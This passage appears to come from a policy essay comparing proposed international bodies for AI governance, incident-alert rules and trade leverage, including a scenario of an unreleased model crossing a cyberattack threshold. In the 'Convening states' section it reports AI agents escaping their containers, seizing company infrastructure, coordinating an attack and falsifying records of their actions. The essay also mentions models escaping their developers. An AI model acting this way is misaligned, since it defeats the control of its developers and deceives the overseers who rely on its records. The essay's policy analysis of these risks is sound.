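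People also dispute how well the original worked. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that there were five recognised nuclear states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more countries have since built the bomb. It credits other countries' restraint mostly to American military protection. That is probably fair for Japan and South Korea, but an ally that gives up a weapon also wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and inspectors can provide that information.

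### Convening states

Of the three functions, calling a meeting requires the least technology. Somebody has to notice that a model has crossed a threshold and tell the body, whose staff then decide whether the report is credible and, if it is, summon the members. Getting that first report is difficult because the developer is usually the first to know and may be the only one.

Even developers sometimes learn late what their own AI agents have done. Trager (2026), a governance researcher at Oxford, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their containers in the spring, took over part of the company's infrastructure and set up a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face. They also falsified the records of what they had done.

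Existing laws would miss many early warnings because they usually apply only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 53, under which the theft of a frontier model counts as a critical incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but will probably never see what the thief does with the model. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in most cases.

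The World Health Organization's regulations offer a better rule, under which a government must report smallpox however few cases it has. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI. They would alert other countries immediately if a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, if somebody stole its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if its developer lost control of it. When they applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination and two for a milder alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, and less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users.

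*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the WHO's emergency committees as a model for responding after the alert. These expert committees can meet within days, but they only advise. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was divided at its first meeting, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. Capable AI agents could do a lot in that time, but an AI body could shorten the debate by agreeing beforehand on which events trigger a meeting and which measures members will at least consider.

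### Compliance without a treaty

An agency with inspectors would need a treaty, and the three best-known alternatives try to avoid one.

Carney's version is a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney once chaired. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, he compared the FSB to a forum Altman had proposed, where countries could set common standards (Hemmadi, 2026). The FSB watches for dangers to the financial system and makes recommendations, which its members' own regulators carry out. In August 2026 it applied this method to AI on a small scale by publishing a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers. The letter warned about frontier models and cyberattacks, and asked authorities to support safe release (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

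The method works in finance because national regulators can already give orders to banks. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI developers, so nobody there could carry out a recommendation. Canada has also described a body that would do more than the FSB, which does not audit individual banks. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called for something "very quickly" but would not confirm that the board would go ahead.

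Trager published his plan the same day. He models it on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping and, above all, on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. These bodies check whether governments regulate companies properly, rather than inspecting the companies themselves. An AI body of this kind would agree on standards, such as outside evaluation of frontier models and strict supervision of AI that builds its own successors. It would then certify the countries that adopt the standards and list those that do not. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had set out the basic scheme three years earlier.

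Members could use trade to put pressure on badly regulated countries. They could refuse AI services from companies whose supply chains pass through those countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or their best models. Middle powers already control chipmaking machines and memory, and Trager adds German optics and materials from Japan and Taiwan to the list. In the FATF's case, banks apply most of the pressure. They face large fines if they mishandle a risky customer, so many stop doing business in blacklisted countries.

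Because laws are public, it is easy to check whether a country has adopted a standard, but enforcement is much harder to check. A government could, for example, pass an excellent law on evaluation but hire too few people to apply it. Trager proposes collecting data from the companies that supply computing power and arranging for leading developers to share information directly. Both sources depend heavily on American companies.

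Hassabis would start in the United States, with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry pays for and a federal agency supervises. Developers of frontier models would at first submit them for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open models, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped that other countries would then adopt the same standards.

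Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that in July the White House was reviewing a proposal modelled on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The proposal stalled after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI objected, and the September accord has no such common examiner. Amodei wants something stronger than either. He favours a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that from its first day could block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

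| Design | Whom it checks | Where its information comes from | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | States | Declarations, inspections, cameras | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Carney's stability board | Members' regulators, perhaps models too | Members' reports and tests | Criticism from other members |
| Trager's standards body | Governments | Public laws, compute suppliers, developers | Listing, then limits on trade |
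| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers | Models submitted before release | Nothing at first; later, no sales in the United States |

Middle powers could also threaten to close their markets to developers that refuse testing before release and independent audits. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose article PYMNTS summarises, would include India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil. Including them would put more of a developer's revenue at stake than the September signatories could.

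### A model crosses a threshold outside the agreement

Suppose a company in a country outside the agreement has trained, but not released, a new model in a data centre with 30,000 H100-equivalents. The company's own tests show that the model can break into power grid control systems without human help, a capability well above the members' threshold.

The members do not meet at this point, because nobody outside the company knows the test result. They may know about the building, since a 30-megawatt site is visible from space, and sales records may show who bought the chips. But they will learn about the model only from a leak, an attack or its release. In this case, an employee tells a newspaper.

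An agency like the IAEA would have no right to enter the data centre, because its inspectors may go only where a state has agreed to let them in. It could report its concern to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a response.

Carney's board could bring the members' regulators together within days and tell power companies which systems to repair or disconnect. It could do nothing to the developer, but this coordination is the only response that would make the members safer in the first week. Valtonen's proposed network could do much the same.

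Under Trager's plan, members would list the country and stop selling it chips and cloud services. The finished model would keep running on the chips the company already has, so the penalty would mostly affect the company's next model. The threat of being cut off would be more useful earlier, while the government was still deciding whether to adopt the standards.

Hassabis's body could demand to test the model if the company wanted American customers. If the company sold only at home, or only to its own country's army, an American test would not affect it. If it published the model for anyone to download, no body, however it was designed, could recall it, and the only options left would be warnings and repairs.

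The outcome also depends on which country it is. A small state that imports all its chips would probably give in to a listing. China makes some of its own chips and would suffer less. If it is the United States, the members would be threatening to cut themselves off from the supplier of most of their processors, cloud services and models. Hassabis's design would then be the only one of the four with direct power over the company, because it would be American law. For Finland this is the most likely case, since the leading developers are American and Washington has refused to join anything.

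### Without Washington and Beijing

The central objection is that a body without the United States and China would not matter. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was keeping to it. Supporters of strict limits largely agree that these two countries matter most. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes them the first members of its governing council and adds others only as needed.

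The objection is close to decisive against verification, because inspectors who could visit Finland, Kenya and Germany but not Texas would see very little frontier training. The objection is much weaker against standards and meetings. Twenty countries can agree on common tests and a shared form for reporting incidents, and can call each other when something goes wrong. They would then be better prepared for an attack even if no developer changed its behaviour.

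Supporters also reply that outsiders may join later. Trager thinks the United States and China probably would, especially if their trading partners had signed. His best evidence is the FATF, which the G7 created in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It grew from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It also acted quickly when needed, adopting rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

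This precedent supports starting with a small group, but not without the United States. American leaders backed the FATF from the beginning, and banks fear a blacklist largely because they need to deal in dollars. The 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which governments agreed on through the OECD in 2021, is a better test because it lost American support. The agreement unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States on returning to office, a former OECD official writes in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

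To deal with holdouts, the tax even let other countries collect what a company's home government left untaxed. But when American legislators prepared a retaliatory tax in 2025, the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies. Trager's trade limits would expose the same governments to the same kind of pressure, and they would have more to lose.

A more encouraging precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In April 1986, the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl disaster until instruments at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the convention, which requires states to report such accidents, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it. Rivals may therefore accept a duty to warn each other, even during a cold war, after one country's silence has embarrassed it and frightened others. But a model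 that escapes its developer produces no fallout for other countries to detect, so small states would depend on employees to speak up and companies to report honestly.

Including China would be a separate difficulty. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the organisation that China has proposed, distinguishes two ways to build an international AI body. A few like-minded countries can agree on substantive rules, or almost every country can join and accept rules that require little. Trager's body needs demanding standards, which suggests a small group of mostly American allies, and China would have good reason to suspect that the rules were aimed at it. China could join a UN agency more easily, but Trump has already rejected that idea.

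American AI companies seem more willing than their government to support an international body. Altman and Amodei both asked for a global organisation that sets AI standards when they spoke at the UN in September, according to Reporter.gr. A body of middle powers could therefore make agreements directly with developers, as the Paris meeting did. It could also build on the minimum standards for internal controls that are due in January under the White House accord. If those standards are sound, foreign governments could recognise them and ask for the auditors' results in return, without the US government having to join. However, companies could still withhold any information they chose, and the body could not check what the auditors had missed.

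LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive at the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 with a common safety agenda and clear red lines. To do that, the countries would have to agree within about six months on at least some of the thresholds promised in Seoul.
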